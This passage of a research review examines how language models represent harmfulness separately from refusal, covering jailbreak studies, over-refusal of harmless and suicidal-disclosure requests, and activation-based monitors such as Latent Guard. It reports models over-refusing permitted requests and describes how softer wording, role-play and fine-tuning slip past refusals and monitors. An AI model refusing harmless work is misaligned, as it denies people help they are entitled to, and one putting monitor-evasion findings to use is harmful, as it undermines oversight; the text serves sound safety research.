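Chua and colleagues also examined whether a model that fails to detect the harm in a prompt detects it while writing the reply. They measured jailbroken replies along their two reply directions, computed from the first 32 tokens of sample replies. The harmfulness direction is harmful minus harmless replies, and the refusal direction is refusals minus harmful replies.

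Replies to persona and rewritten prompts scored highly on both the harmfulness and refusal directions, even though the rewritten prompts had looked harmless at the last instruction token. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it, but that the refusal signal comes too late to change the reply. Their training method therefore acts on the reply as well as the prompt.

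The claim about recognition goes further than the measurement supports. To continue a text, a language model has to represent its subject, so even a model with no safety training would produce different activations for a passage about explosives than for one about gardening. The reply harmfulness direction is the difference in activations between harmful replies and replies to ordinary requests, so it could represent dangerous subjects without any assessment of harm.

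A better test would compare replies that share a subject but differ in harmfulness. For example, a direction that represents harm should separate a warning about how a fraud works from instructions for committing it. Steering along the direction could also show whether it affects what the model says about its own text. Chua and colleagues report neither test.

CodeAttack prompts drew harmful replies but scored weakly on both axes, which suggests that a prompt's form also affects its scores. The model may recognise less harm in code than in prose, or a direction computed mostly from prose may fit code badly.

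The refusal signal in the reply also follows partly from how the researchers built the directions. Along the refusal direction, the gap between the average harmful reply and the average harmless one is

$$\hat v_r'^{\top}\left(\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}\right) = \lVert v'_h \rVert \cos(v'_h, v'_r)$$

where each $\bar h$ is the average activation for that kind of reply, $\hat v_r'$ is the reply refusal direction scaled to length one, and $v'_h$, the reply harmfulness direction before scaling, is the difference in brackets. With the layer 27 cosines of 0.27 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen, two averages 10 units apart would put harmful replies 2.7 units above harmless ones on the refusal direction in Llama and 6.9 units above them in Qwen. These gaps would exist even if the model had no tendency to refuse. A jailbroken reply that resembles other harmful replies will inherit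 the gap, so its high refusal score is weak evidence of a refusal that came too late.

*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tests a reply signal in diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of a reply over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The researchers trained a classifier on activations at the reply positions and grouped its scores by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. A classifier that only detected a coming refusal would give high scores to harmless requests that the model refused and low scores to harmful requests that it answered.

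The scores did not follow that pattern, which suggests a signal related to harm. But a tenth of the refused harmless requests scored above 0.917, so the researchers think information about refusal contributes in some cases. At the first step every reply position is still blank, so a signal there could come from the subject of the request but not from the subject of the reply.

### Readings that an attack cannot change

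Kwon (2026) found in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* that when an attack supplied the opening words of a model's reply, refusals dropped sharply, but a probe still classified the requests as harmful.

Part of this result is true by construction. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the opening of the reply, which comes after the prompt, can't alter any activation in the prompt. The probe therefore receives the same activations with and without the attack, whether or not the attack succeeds. Kwon acknowledges this and contrasts the attack with jailbreaks that change the prompt.

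The experiment does show that the models had formed a strong signal on the requests they then answered. However, the probe read the last token before the reply, so it may have partly detected a refusal that the model was heading toward before the attack took effect.

The same reasoning applies within a prompt, because text placed after a request can't change the activations for the request's own tokens. This affects a study of role-play, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026), which paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, form and output format, and placed both in the same role-play prompts. Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With role-play, they refused between 0% and 10.4%, averaged over four such prompts.

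They then measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests survived the role-play:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta^{\top} r}{\lVert r \rVert^{2}}$$

where $r$ is the average difference without role-play and $\delta$ is the average difference with it. If $r$ were (4, 0) and $\delta$ were (3, 1), the ratio would be 12/16, or 0.75, meaning that three quarters of the original difference remained.

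The table gives the ranges in the late layers of three models for AdvBench requests that the models refused without role-play.

| Where the researchers measured | Role-play removed the refusal | The model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of the request | 0.75–0.80 | — |
| Template tokens that open the reply | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

When role-play jailbreaks succeeded, most of the difference within each pair remained at the request, but little remained where the reply begins. Because the pairs share a topic, subject matter explains less of this difference than in comparisons of AdvBench with everyday instructions.

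To test whether the loss at the start of the reply matters, the researchers also added the missing difference back at those tokens. The models then refused again, in up to 100% of cases at the best settings. That figure is optimistic because the researchers had computed the difference from the same requests they tested it on.

The high ratio at the request needs to be interpreted with more caution. Chowdhury and colleagues divided the role-play prompts into a persona, a scenario and closing instructions. Without a persona, adding the closing instructions to the scenario raised harmful compliance by 53.7 percentage points, while adding the scenario to the closing instructions raised it by 38.4. The closing instructions had the larger effect, but they can't have lowered the reading at the request because they come after it. The researchers acknowledge that the two sets of tokens receive different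 context.

The last token of the instruction, which Zhao and colleagues use, is a fairer place to test whether the model still represents a request as harmful during a jailbreak, because by that token the model has read everything the attacker wrote.

### Studies that find a drop in harmfulness

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, concluded instead that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken a model's representation of a request's harmfulness. They tested 25 types of jailbreak on 352 harmful prompts with four chat models (Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B).

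Researchers had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words, and used the average difference in activations between the two versions as a harmfulness direction. They then measured the cosine similarity between this direction and the activations at the end of the instruction. The similarity was clearly lower for successful jailbreaks than for the same kinds of request without a jailbreak. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT.

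The size of the drop in the harmfulness reading did not predict which attacks worked best. Two attacks that mix the harmful request with harmless writing tasks lowered the reading most, but one of them succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A persona attack lowered it relatively little but succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen1.5. Ball and colleagues concluded that jailbreaks may succeed in ways other than suppressing the harmfulness signal, and noted that their evidence was correlational.

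Token position explains much of the conflict with Zhao and colleagues. Ball and colleagues measured at what they call the "last instruction token", which is actually the template token that closes the instruction. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at that position reflect refusal, so attacks that suppressed refusal but not the harmfulness signal should cause a drop there.

Evidence from interventions supports this reading. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for the smallest changes to activations that make a model refuse a jailbreak prompt. In early layers, these changes fell mostly on the instruction tokens, while the template tokens had more influence in the middle layers, where Ball and colleagues worked.

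For each type of jailbreak, the researchers also computed the average change in activations that it caused at the closing tag. They then subtracted this vector while the model answered jailbreak prompts of other types that had previously worked. On average, at most 14% of those prompts still worked, compared with 57% to 71% when they subtracted a random vector. Very different attacks therefore cause a similar change at the end of the prompt, as they would if they all suppressed the same refusal signal.

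Token position does not explain everything, however. Because Arditi and colleagues had linked the closing tag to refusal, Ball and colleagues repeated their own analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The reductions were smaller in every model except MPT, but the conclusions were similar. This only weakens the objection, because they changed how they computed the direction, and a jailbroken prompt's activation at the closing tag would still reflect the coming answer.

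Differences between attacks don't seem to be the main reason the studies disagree. Ball and colleagues' attacks included personas, and suffixes made with the same method that Zhao and colleagues used. In the later studies, these types of attack tended to leave the harmfulness signal in place, so the studies disagree even on the same types of attack.

Within each study, the results vary with the type of attack. Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness at the last instruction token and still found low readings for rewritten requests and code on Llama, and Zhao and colleagues found negative scores for some persuasion prompts. A real loss of the harm signal is most plausible for these attacks. The mixed writing tasks may lower the reading simply because most of the text in those prompts is harmless.

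*JailbreakLens* (2024) concludes, like Ball and colleagues, that jailbreaks work mainly by deceiving the model about harm, though to different degrees. Part of its evidence comes from converting Llama 2's activations into the words they favour at each layer. Activations from most jailbreak prompts favoured the same kinds of words as those from safe prompts. For some optimised attacks, however, refusal words remained likely and agreeable words overtook them only in the final layers, which the paper interprets as a failure to deceive the model. But the favoured words show what the model is about to say, so this method can't distinguish a model that has missed the harm from one that has recognised it and is going to answer anyway.

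Ball and colleagues also used different models (Vicuna, Qwen1.5 and MPT) from Zhao and colleagues (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2), and weaker safety training could change how harmfulness and refusal relate. Running the same suffixes and personas on one set of models, and taking readings at both the last instruction token and the closing tag, would separate the effect of the model from that of the token.

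## Over-refusal: harmless requests that are refused anyway

A model that refuses a harmless request, such as XSTest's question about strangling options, may represent the request as harmful, perhaps because "strangle" usually describes violence. It could also represent the request as harmless but still refuse, if the wording triggers a refusal without affecting its representation of harmfulness.

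The user sees the same reply either way, but the fault lies in a different part of the model, so the remedy differs too:

| | The model refuses | The model answers |
|---|---|---|
| High harmfulness signal | Correct if the request is harmful. If it is harmless, the model has misjudged it, and developers need to improve how it recognises harm. | Usually a jailbreak or a lapse. Developers need to make the harmfulness signal trigger a refusal. |
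| Low harmfulness signal | Usually over-refusal. Developers need to weaken whatever triggers the refusal and leave the harmfulness signal alone. | Correct if the request is harmless. If it is harmful, the model has missed the harm, and developers need to improve how it recognises harm. |

The wrong remedy for over-refusal can make a model worse. If the model mistakes harmless requests for harmful ones, suppressing its refusals leaves that mistake in place and probably makes it answer harmful requests too. If its harmfulness signal is already right, retraining it to recognise harm alters a signal that didn't need fixing.

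### Evidence for both causes

At the last instruction token, models' hidden states for the XSTest questions they refuse cluster with those for harmless requests. This suggests that models refuse these questions without representing them as harmful. Zhao and colleagues take this as support for an older hypothesis that shallow features of a request's wording can trigger a refusal.

There is also some evidence that models misjudge harmless requests. In the July 2026 study of attacks that supply the opening of a reply, Kwon trained a harm probe on AdvBench requests and Alpaca instructions. The probe separated plain harmful requests from plain harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in each of four models. On XSTest, which contains 250 harmless questions and 200 contrasting unsafe ones, the AUROC was only 0.79. The harmless questions scored 0.21 on average and the unsafe ones 0.49, on a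 scale from 0 to 1.

Alpaca instructions averaged about 0.04, so alarming wording moves harmless questions towards the harmful side. Among the harmless questions with alarming wording, 12% scored above 0.5. The unsafe questions moved further, from about 0.97 on AdvBench to 0.49, which suggests that much of the lost accuracy comes from the probe being tuned to AdvBench's phrasing.

The same study has stronger evidence for refusal without a harmfulness signal. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 59% of a sample of XSTest's harmless questions, but their average harmfulness score was only 0.225. If about 12% of this sample also scored above 0.5, then roughly four in five of the refusals came with a low score. That estimate may be too high, because XSTest's unsafe questions average just under 0.5, and a lower cut-off would count more of the refusals as misjudgements. It may also be too low, because the scores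 were read just before the reply, and some of the higher ones may reflect the coming refusal.

Kwon's study also shows how over-refusal can mislead researchers who compare directions. An earlier version used XSTest to compute one direction for harm and another for refusal. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in the deep layers, and Kwon concluded that refusal depends on something separate from harm. Kwon later withdrew that conclusion because the model had refused so many alarming but harmless questions that the refusal direction partly represented alarming wording. When Kwon varied harm and alarming words separately, harm had the larger effect on refusals, with a regression coefficient of 5.12 compared with 2.20.

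*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) offers further support for the view that models refuse harmless requests because they misjudge them as harmful. An intervention that made models refuse harmful prompts they had previously answered also made them refuse some harmless ones, which lay closer to the boundary between harmful and harmless than those the models still answered. Because the intervention itself pushed the models towards refusing, this shows which requests are most at risk of over-refusal, but not why an unmodified model refuses them.

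Models that reason before they reply sometimes state the misjudgement in their reasoning. *Reasoning-to-Defend* (2025) describes a model that reasons about safety and is asked the question about strangling options. It correctly recalls that a strangle is an options strategy, but still finds the question "a bit concerning" and suggests diversification or a financial adviser. This is a single example, and a model's written reasoning may not match what its activations represent.

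### Removing a false-refusal vector

If a model refuses harmless requests without representing them as harmful, it should be possible to remove those refusals and keep the correct ones. In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried to do this by ablating a single vector.

The researchers collected 128 requests from OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that models are especially prone to refuse, and kept only those that inclined the model to refuse. They subtracted the model's mean activations on Alpaca instructions from its mean activations on these requests to get a false-refusal vector $w$, and did the same with harmful requests to get a true-refusal vector $v$. They computed both vectors at the template tokens after the request, choosing the layer and token where ablation reduced refusals most.

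Ablating $w$ alone did not work, because it also made Llama 2 (7B) answer many harmful requests:

| Vector ablated from Llama 2 (7B) | Harmful requests answered | OR-Bench-Hard requests answered | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| True-refusal vector | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| False-refusal vector | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False-refusal vector without its true-refusal component | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

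The XSTest column covers 66 harmless questions that this model was especially inclined to refuse, so it answered few of them at first.

The last row uses a corrected vector, made like Park and colleagues' category residuals by subtracting the part of $w$ that lies along the true-refusal vector:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,(\hat v^{\top} w)\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one and $\lambda$ sets how much of the shared part to remove. Suppose $\hat v$ were (1, 0) and $w$ were (3, 4). With $\lambda = 1$, the corrected vector is (0, 4), so ablating it leaves the component along $\hat v$ untouched in that layer. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it is (1.5, 4), and ablating it also removes some of the true-refusal signal.

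With $\lambda = 1$, the method reduced over-refusal in all five models tested, with little change in how they handled harmful requests. The table gives the share of requests each model answered, before and after ablation:

| Model | Harmful requests | OR-Bench-Hard | XSTest (the 66 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma (7B) | 3.2% → 2.3% | 60.9% → 74.2% | 56.1% → 57.6% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 3.1% → 6.1% | 27.3% → 47.6% | 86.4% → 93.9% |
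| Llama 2 (7B) | 1.6% → 5.4% | 14.8% → 65.6% | 13.6% → 42.4% |
| Llama 2 (13B) | 1.6% → 2.3% | 5.5% → 26.7% | 24.3% → 34.8% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 2.3% → 0.8% | 4.7% → 30.5% | 40.9% → 51.5% |

For Llama 2 (7B), the paper gives two XSTest results after ablation, 57.6% and 42.4%, from the same starting rate. Either would be a large improvement. Scores on tests of general ability changed by less than one point. Developers can build the ablation into the weights, so it adds no computation when the model runs.

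The improvement was largest on OR-Bench-Hard, the set of harmless requests used to compute the vector. On OKTest, another such set, the share of requests that Llama 2 (7B) answered rose only from 59% to 65%, and Llama 3's share fell from 96% to 95%. So the vector mostly corrects the kind of over-refusal it was computed from.

Some refusals also persist after the full correction. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama 2 (7B) still refused with $\lambda = 1$, answered with warnings at 0.8 and gave plain instructions at 0.6. Wang and colleagues explain that the question shares a feature, violence, with harmful requests, and that the correction preserves any shared feature. This is consistent with the model misjudging the fish question as harmful. But the shared part could also be the refusal signal itself, since both vectors came from template tokens, where refusal is strongest,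 and the researchers did not measure harmfulness separately.

Lowering $\lambda$ far enough to get such requests answered can also make a model answer harmful ones. At 0.6, Llama 2 (7B) outlined a browser extension that would charge shoppers different prices depending on their gender and ethnicity, which it had refused to do at 1. The researchers recommend values between 0.8 and 1 for Gemma, Llama 3 and Llama 2 (7B). Lower values worked for Llama 2 (13B) because its two vectors were already better separated.

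### Over-refusal that depends on the task

Wang and colleagues treated over-refusal as one vector per model. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, argue that one vector can't be enough, because the over-refusal direction changes with the user's task.

Another kind of over-refusal occurs when the task is benign but the text it applies to is alarming. For example, a user might ask for the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" One study tested Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks: sentiment analysis, translation, answering questions about a supplied text, decrypting a cipher and rephrasing. It did not count rephrasing as benign, since making a harmful passage more persuasive can itself be harmful. The model wrongly refused 48 requests, all of them for sentiment analysis or translation.

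At the final token, the researchers computed an over-refusal direction from the wrongly refused requests and a harmful-refusal direction from the refused harmful ones, each compared with benign requests that the model answered. The two kinds of direction differed in several respects:

- The harmful-refusal direction was much the same across tasks, while the over-refusal direction varied from one task to another.
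- The cosine between the harmful-refusal direction and the average over-refusal direction was only 0.41 at layer 17.
- In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task. Wrongly refused requests stayed within their own task's group, close to requests that the model answered.
- In a larger set with twelve tasks, the single best direction captured 79.7% of the harmful-refusal directions but only 46.9% of the over-refusal ones.

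The partial overlap means that removing the harmful-refusal direction reduces both over-refusal and correct refusals. Ablating it lowered over-refusal from 55% to 25% and refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%, a larger drop. A steering method that adapts to the task, which the group had developed earlier, cut over-refusal to zero but also cut refusals of harmful requests to 30%. The researchers advise using this method only in settings that a developer is confident are benign.

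The evidence that over-refusal needs several directions is convincing only for Llama. When Maskey and colleagues repeated the analysis on the twelve tasks, the single best direction captured 74.6% of the over-refusal directions in Qwen2.5-7B and 67.3% in Gemma-3-4B. These shares are only 4.3 and 6.2 percentage points lower than for harmful refusals, whereas the gap in Llama is 32.8 points. The cosine similarity between the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions was 0.90 in Gemma and 0.67 in Llama. In some models, one direction may therefore work nearly as well for over-refusal as for harmful refusals.

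The study also does not show which of the two causes is at work. A probe distinguished over-refusals from refusals of harmful requests almost perfectly from the first layer, but the researchers suspect that it relied on differences in wording and data source. Measuring harmfulness at the last instruction token might not settle the question either, because the user's text in many of these prompts ends with the alarming passage. A high score there could be accurate for the passage but wrong for the task.

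### Replies to people who disclose suicidal thoughts

A person who tells a chat model about suicidal thoughts is usually looking for support. Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (*Risk and Refusal*, 2026) tested in October 2026 how eight models reply to such disclosures, using about 3,200 social media posts from three datasets. They counted a reply as a refusal if the model declined to help or offered only a referral or generic sympathy without engaging with the post. Phi-4-mini refused 21% to 28% of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B refused 10% to 19%. Most of the other models rarely refused.

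To test whether the general refusal mechanism was responsible, the researchers computed a refusal direction from ordinary harmful and harmless instructions, none about suicide or self-harm. This direction still predicted which posts the models would explicitly refuse, with an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama and 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi.

They then ablated this direction on a set of posts, about half of which had drawn refusals. Llama's refusal rate fell from 30–39% to below 1%. Phi's explicit refusals also fell below 1%, from 20–31%, but it still answered many posts with only referrals or generic sympathy, so its total refusal rate fell to 10–19%. Ablating a random direction had little effect. The general mechanism therefore causes most of the explicit refusals in these two models.

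Suppressing it did not produce better replies. A language model acting as judge checked each reply for 29 possible faults, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information. The results for the Reddit posts were:

| Model | Replies with at least one fault | Same, refusal direction ablated | Replies that name the suicide risk | Same, refusal direction ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
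| Phi-4-mini | 44.7% | 71.4% | 49.8% | 38.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.2% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 52.6% |

Across the six comparisons (two models on three datasets), the share of faulty replies rose in five and stayed the same in one, while the models named the risk less often in all six. Some of the increase may come from longer, more specific replies, which give a judge more to object to, but that wouldn't explain why the models named the risk less often.

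These posts are hard to place in the table of harmfulness and refusal because they describe a real danger to the person writing. A high harmfulness signal might therefore be accurate and a refusal still wrong. Goel and colleagues did not measure harmfulness separately from refusal, and they note that their results do not establish that models interpret the posts as harmful requests.

Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts didn't reliably help either. On the Reddit posts, it cut Llama's refusals from 12.9% to 1.2% but raised its share of faulty replies from 55.5% to 71.8%. The models did much better with a protocol, written with clinicians, for acknowledging distress, asking about immediate safety and directing people to support. With the protocol alone, faults fell significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons across models and datasets, and refusals fell in the models that had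 refused most.

The protocol also lowered Phi's activations along the refusal direction. When the researchers kept the protocol but added this lost component back, refusals of the Reddit posts rose from 1.7% to 10.5%. Even then, only 3.7% of the replies had a fault, compared with 44.7% without the protocol, so most of the protocol's benefit came from changing what the model wrote rather than from suppressing refusal.

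## Using the harmfulness signal as a monitor

The harmfulness score can correctly classify a request even when the model's reply is wrong, so Zhao and colleagues used it to build a monitor called Latent Guard, intended to catch harmful requests before the model answers them and to identify over-refusals.

### How Latent Guard works

To set up Latent Guard for a particular chat model, a developer:

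1. collects 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests
2. runs them through the model and records each one's activation at the last instruction token in every layer
3. averages the harmful and the harmless activations separately, which gives two reference vectors per layer

When a new request arrives, the monitor computes its harmfulness score from these vectors and flags the request if the score is positive.

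This is much simpler than training a classifier because there are no weights to fit. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so its reference vectors contain about 262,000 numbers.

The examples were mainly the requests used to compute the group centres in the clustering test. To make the monitor more accurate, the researchers added AdvBench and JailbreakBench requests that the model had answered, and SORRY-Bench requests that it had refused.

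Latent Guard needs almost no extra computation because it uses activations that the chat model already computes when it reads the request. It adds two cosine similarities per layer, whereas a separate guard model has to process the whole request. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, timed three guard models with 7 to 9 billion parameters at 50 to 90 milliseconds per request. His own probe took about 4 milliseconds when it shared the chat model's computation, although he ran it on a different graphics card. Latent Guard took 16 milliseconds without sharing that computation.

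The score is also ready before the model writes the first word of its reply, so the operator can block the request at that point. Computing the score requires access to the model's activations, which a business that uses another company's model over the internet doesn't have.

### Comparison with Llama Guard 3

Zhao and colleagues compared Latent Guard with Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. They tested both on prompts that the chat model had handled wrongly: successful jailbreaks, harmful SORRY-Bench requests that it answered, and harmless XSTest questions that it refused. The table gives the percentage that each monitor classified correctly.

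| Prompts | Llama 2: Latent Guard | Llama 2: Llama Guard 3 | Llama 3: Latent Guard | Llama 3: Llama Guard 3 | Qwen2: Latent Guard | Qwen2: Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 97.8 |
| Persuasion | 41.6 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 6.8 | 75.0 | 17.8 |
| Jailbreak templates | 100.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 50.0 | 53.5 | 91.4 |
| Harmful, answered without a jailbreak | 93.9 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 37.3 | 54.6 | 59.4 |
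| Harmless, refused | 100.0 | 84.4 | 78.5 | 50.0 | 91.6 | 50.0 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in three. Its largest and most consistent advantage was on persuasion, where Llama Guard 3 missed every prompt that had worked on Llama 2, though Latent Guard still missed more than half of those prompts. It compared worst on jailbreak templates for Qwen2, where it missed nearly half of the prompts and Llama Guard 3 missed fewer than one in ten.

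Scores for different chat models are not comparable, because each test set contains only prompts that succeeded against that model. This is why Llama Guard 3 catches 76% of the template prompts in one test set, 50% in another and 91.4% in a third, even though the classifier is the same.

The last two rows probably overstate Latent Guard's performance. The refused harmless questions come from XSTest, which also supplied some of Latent Guard's harmless examples, and the harmful requests that the models answered come from SORRY-Bench, which supplied some of its harmful examples. The test requests were new to Latent Guard, but they resembled those examples in style and subject matter. Llama Guard 3 received no examples from the researchers.

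### Requests unlike the examples

Zhao and colleagues also tested the monitors on two collections that had not supplied any examples. ToxicChat consists of real conversations between users and a chatbot. The percentages below show how many of its messages each monitor flagged:

| Monitor | Unsafe messages flagged | Safe messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 47.2% | 7.4% |
| Latent Guard on Qwen2 | 34.0% | 19.9% |
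| Latent Guard on Llama 3 | 31.7% | 16.5% |
| Latent Guard on Llama 2 | 72.7% | 64.7% |

Every version of Latent Guard was worse than Llama Guard 3 at telling unsafe messages from safe ones. The Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught fewer unsafe messages and raised more than twice as many false alarms. The Llama 2 version flagged most messages of both kinds, so its flags were weak evidence that a message was unsafe. That version had correctly left every refused XSTest question unflagged, which suggests that a cut-off of zero can work well on familiar requests and badly on others.

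The second collection, which OpenAI released for testing content moderation, contains harmful texts in eight categories. Most are statements rather than requests, so they are quite different from the examples used to compute the reference vectors. The table gives the percentage of harmful texts that each monitor caught. The last column shows the results after the researchers added a few harmful examples from this collection to those used to compute the harmful reference vectors.

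| Category | Llama Guard 3 | Latent Guard on Llama 2 | Latent Guard on Qwen2 | Latent Guard on Qwen2, examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 92.4 | 82.3 | 21.5 | 94.1 |
| Hate | 74.7 | 81.5 | 39.5 | 91.9 |
| Self-harm | 72.5 | 94.1 | 50.9 | 92.1 |
| Violence | 75.5 | 79.8 | 37.2 | 88.3 |
| Harassment | 51.3 | 86.8 | 34.2 | 94.7 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 94.2 | 84.7 | 20.0 | 94.1 |
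| Hate with threats of violence | 90.2 | 80.5 | 36.6 | 90.2 |
| Graphic violence | 50.0 | 83.3 | 20.8 | 83.3 |

Latent Guard on Qwen2 missed about half or more of the texts in every category, and the results for Llama 3 were similar. The Qwen2 version rated an antisemitic passage about capitalism as the least harmful text in the hate category.

The researchers suggest Llama 2 is the exception because its harmfulness directions vary less between kinds of harm, so an unfamiliar kind is more likely to fall near the harmful reference vectors. But the ToxicChat results suggest a simpler explanation. A monitor that flags nearly two thirds of safe messages will also catch most harmful ones, regardless of what it is detecting.

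Adding examples, such as 50 texts from the sexual category, greatly improved detection. Afterwards, the Qwen2 and Llama 3 versions caught between 83% and 96% of the texts in each category, and all three versions matched or beat Llama Guard 3 in most categories.

This gain is hard to interpret because the comparison covers only harmful categories. Accuracy on Qwen2 rose steeply even in categories that have little to do with sexual content, such as harassment. The added examples may have improved the monitor's detection of harm, or they may have moved the harmful reference vectors towards the style of online posts, in which case the monitor would flag harmless posts too. Testing it on the harmless texts in the same collection would distinguish these explanations.

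Zhao and colleagues warn that the comparison with Llama Guard 3 may be unfair to Latent Guard. Meta trained Llama Guard 3 on a large, carefully chosen dataset covering many kinds of harm, probably including texts similar to those in the tests, while Latent Guard relies on 200 examples from a few sources. They regard Latent Guard's failures on unfamiliar text as a limitation for practical use. The difference in training data is a reasonable explanation for why Latent Guard lost, but an operator choosing a monitor would care mainly about which one works on users' messages.

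### Tests at a fixed false-alarm rate

A monitor can catch more harmful requests by flagging more requests overall, so a fair comparison of monitors holds the false alarm rate constant. A common choice is to set each monitor's cut-off so that it flags 1% of harmless requests.

When harmful requests are rare, even a 1% false positive rate can make most flags wrong. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. At this setting, the monitor flags about 10,000 harmless requests. If it also catches 576 of the harmful ones, only about one flag in 18 is correct.

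Llorente-Saguer measured that catch rate when he compared Latent Guard with his own probe and three guard models. The harmful requests were plainly worded and came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and HarmBench, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca and XSTest.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful requests caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard (7 billion parameters) | 0.998 | 99.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) | 0.994 | 93.2% |
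| Llorente-Saguer's probe | 0.982 | 79.7% |
| Latent Guard | 0.959 | 57.6% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion) | 0.939 | 30.4% |

At a 1% false alarm rate, Latent Guard missed about six times as many harmful requests as Llama Guard 3, although their AUROCs look close (0.959 and 0.994). The gap was widest when the harmless requests were the alarming-sounding questions from XSTest. In that comparison, Latent Guard caught 31.0% of the HarmBench requests and Llama Guard 3 caught 86.9%.

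These requests don't hide what they ask for, which suits a text classifier. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested requests that do hide it. He used indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests. Gemma-4-31B, the chat model in his main experiments, answered 340 of the indirect versions and only 12 of the blunt ones. He counted a request as answered if the model complied in at least one of eight attempts.

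Karne then rebuilt Latent Guard with 200 examples from another dataset and set its cut-off to flag 1% of 10,000 ordinary user messages. The rebuilt monitor caught 66% of the indirect requests that the model refused but only 24% of those that the model answered. A monitor adds protection only on requests that the model would answer, since the model already refuses the others.

Llama Guard 3 caught only 4% of the same answered requests, fewer than Latent Guard, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' results on persuasion. But gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, the strongest text classifier that Karne tested, caught 55%, more than Latent Guard. It is also unclear whether Latent Guard is better than Llama Guard 3, because Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) found in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that Llama Guard 3 did better on reworded requests in all 15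 models they tested.

The position of the cut-off explains Latent Guard's result in Karne's experiment. On average, the requests that Gemma answered had harm readings only 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations above those of ordinary messages, while the requests it refused had readings 3.1 to 4.9 above. The cut-off for 1% false alarms was 2.1, between the two groups. Lowering it to flag 10% of ordinary messages still left half of the answered indirect requests below it.

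Softer wording therefore weakened both the harm signal and the refusal. Karne had two automatic graders judge the replies against the original request. For 86% of the requests that the model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. This is evidence against the objection that the lower reading is correct because indirect requests are less harmful.

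### Persistence after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a small number of examples in which it complies with harmful requests can undo much of its safety training. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 such examples. The models began to answer harmful requests that were not in the examples. But the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed, regardless of the number of examples, so Latent Guard would still flag them.

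The refusal direction also survived fine-tuning. The researchers took the average activation at the last template token for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now answered, and subtracted the average for ordinary harmless requests. Adding the difference to the activations of harmless requests still made the model refuse them, though slightly less often after more fine-tuning. The model was now answering both groups, so this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that activations at that token reflect only whether the model will refuse.

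*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (Tian et al., 2026) found a similar split in three other models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples, the models complied with 97% to 98% of a set of harmful requests. Probes still distinguished harmful from harmless requests, with an AUROC above 0.97 in the late layers, and their accuracy across the layers was nearly the same as before fine-tuning.

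One likely reason is that models learn to recognise harm mostly during pretraining, as Weng and colleagues' results suggest. Fine-tuning on compliant replies trains the model to respond differently to harmful requests, and it can learn to do so without losing the ability to distinguish them from harmless ones.

Tian et al. trained new probes on each fine-tuned model, so their result shows that the harmfulness information remains after fine-tuning, but not that a monitor built beforehand would still find it. Zhao et al.'s result is more direct, but they describe their test as narrow. Neither group tested whether an attacker who knew about the monitor could train the model to lower its harmfulness score.

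The signal's persistence is also useful only to someone who controls how the model runs, because a person who downloads a model and removes its refusals can leave the monitor out. It mainly benefits companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, since they could keep the monitor in place even if the customer's data weakens the model's refusals.

### Persistence after removal of the refusal direction

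Llorente-Saguer tested whether the harm signal also survives editing the refusal direction out of a model's weights. He compared the base, chat and edited versions of four small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. For each version, he computed a harm direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and used it to detect harmful requests.

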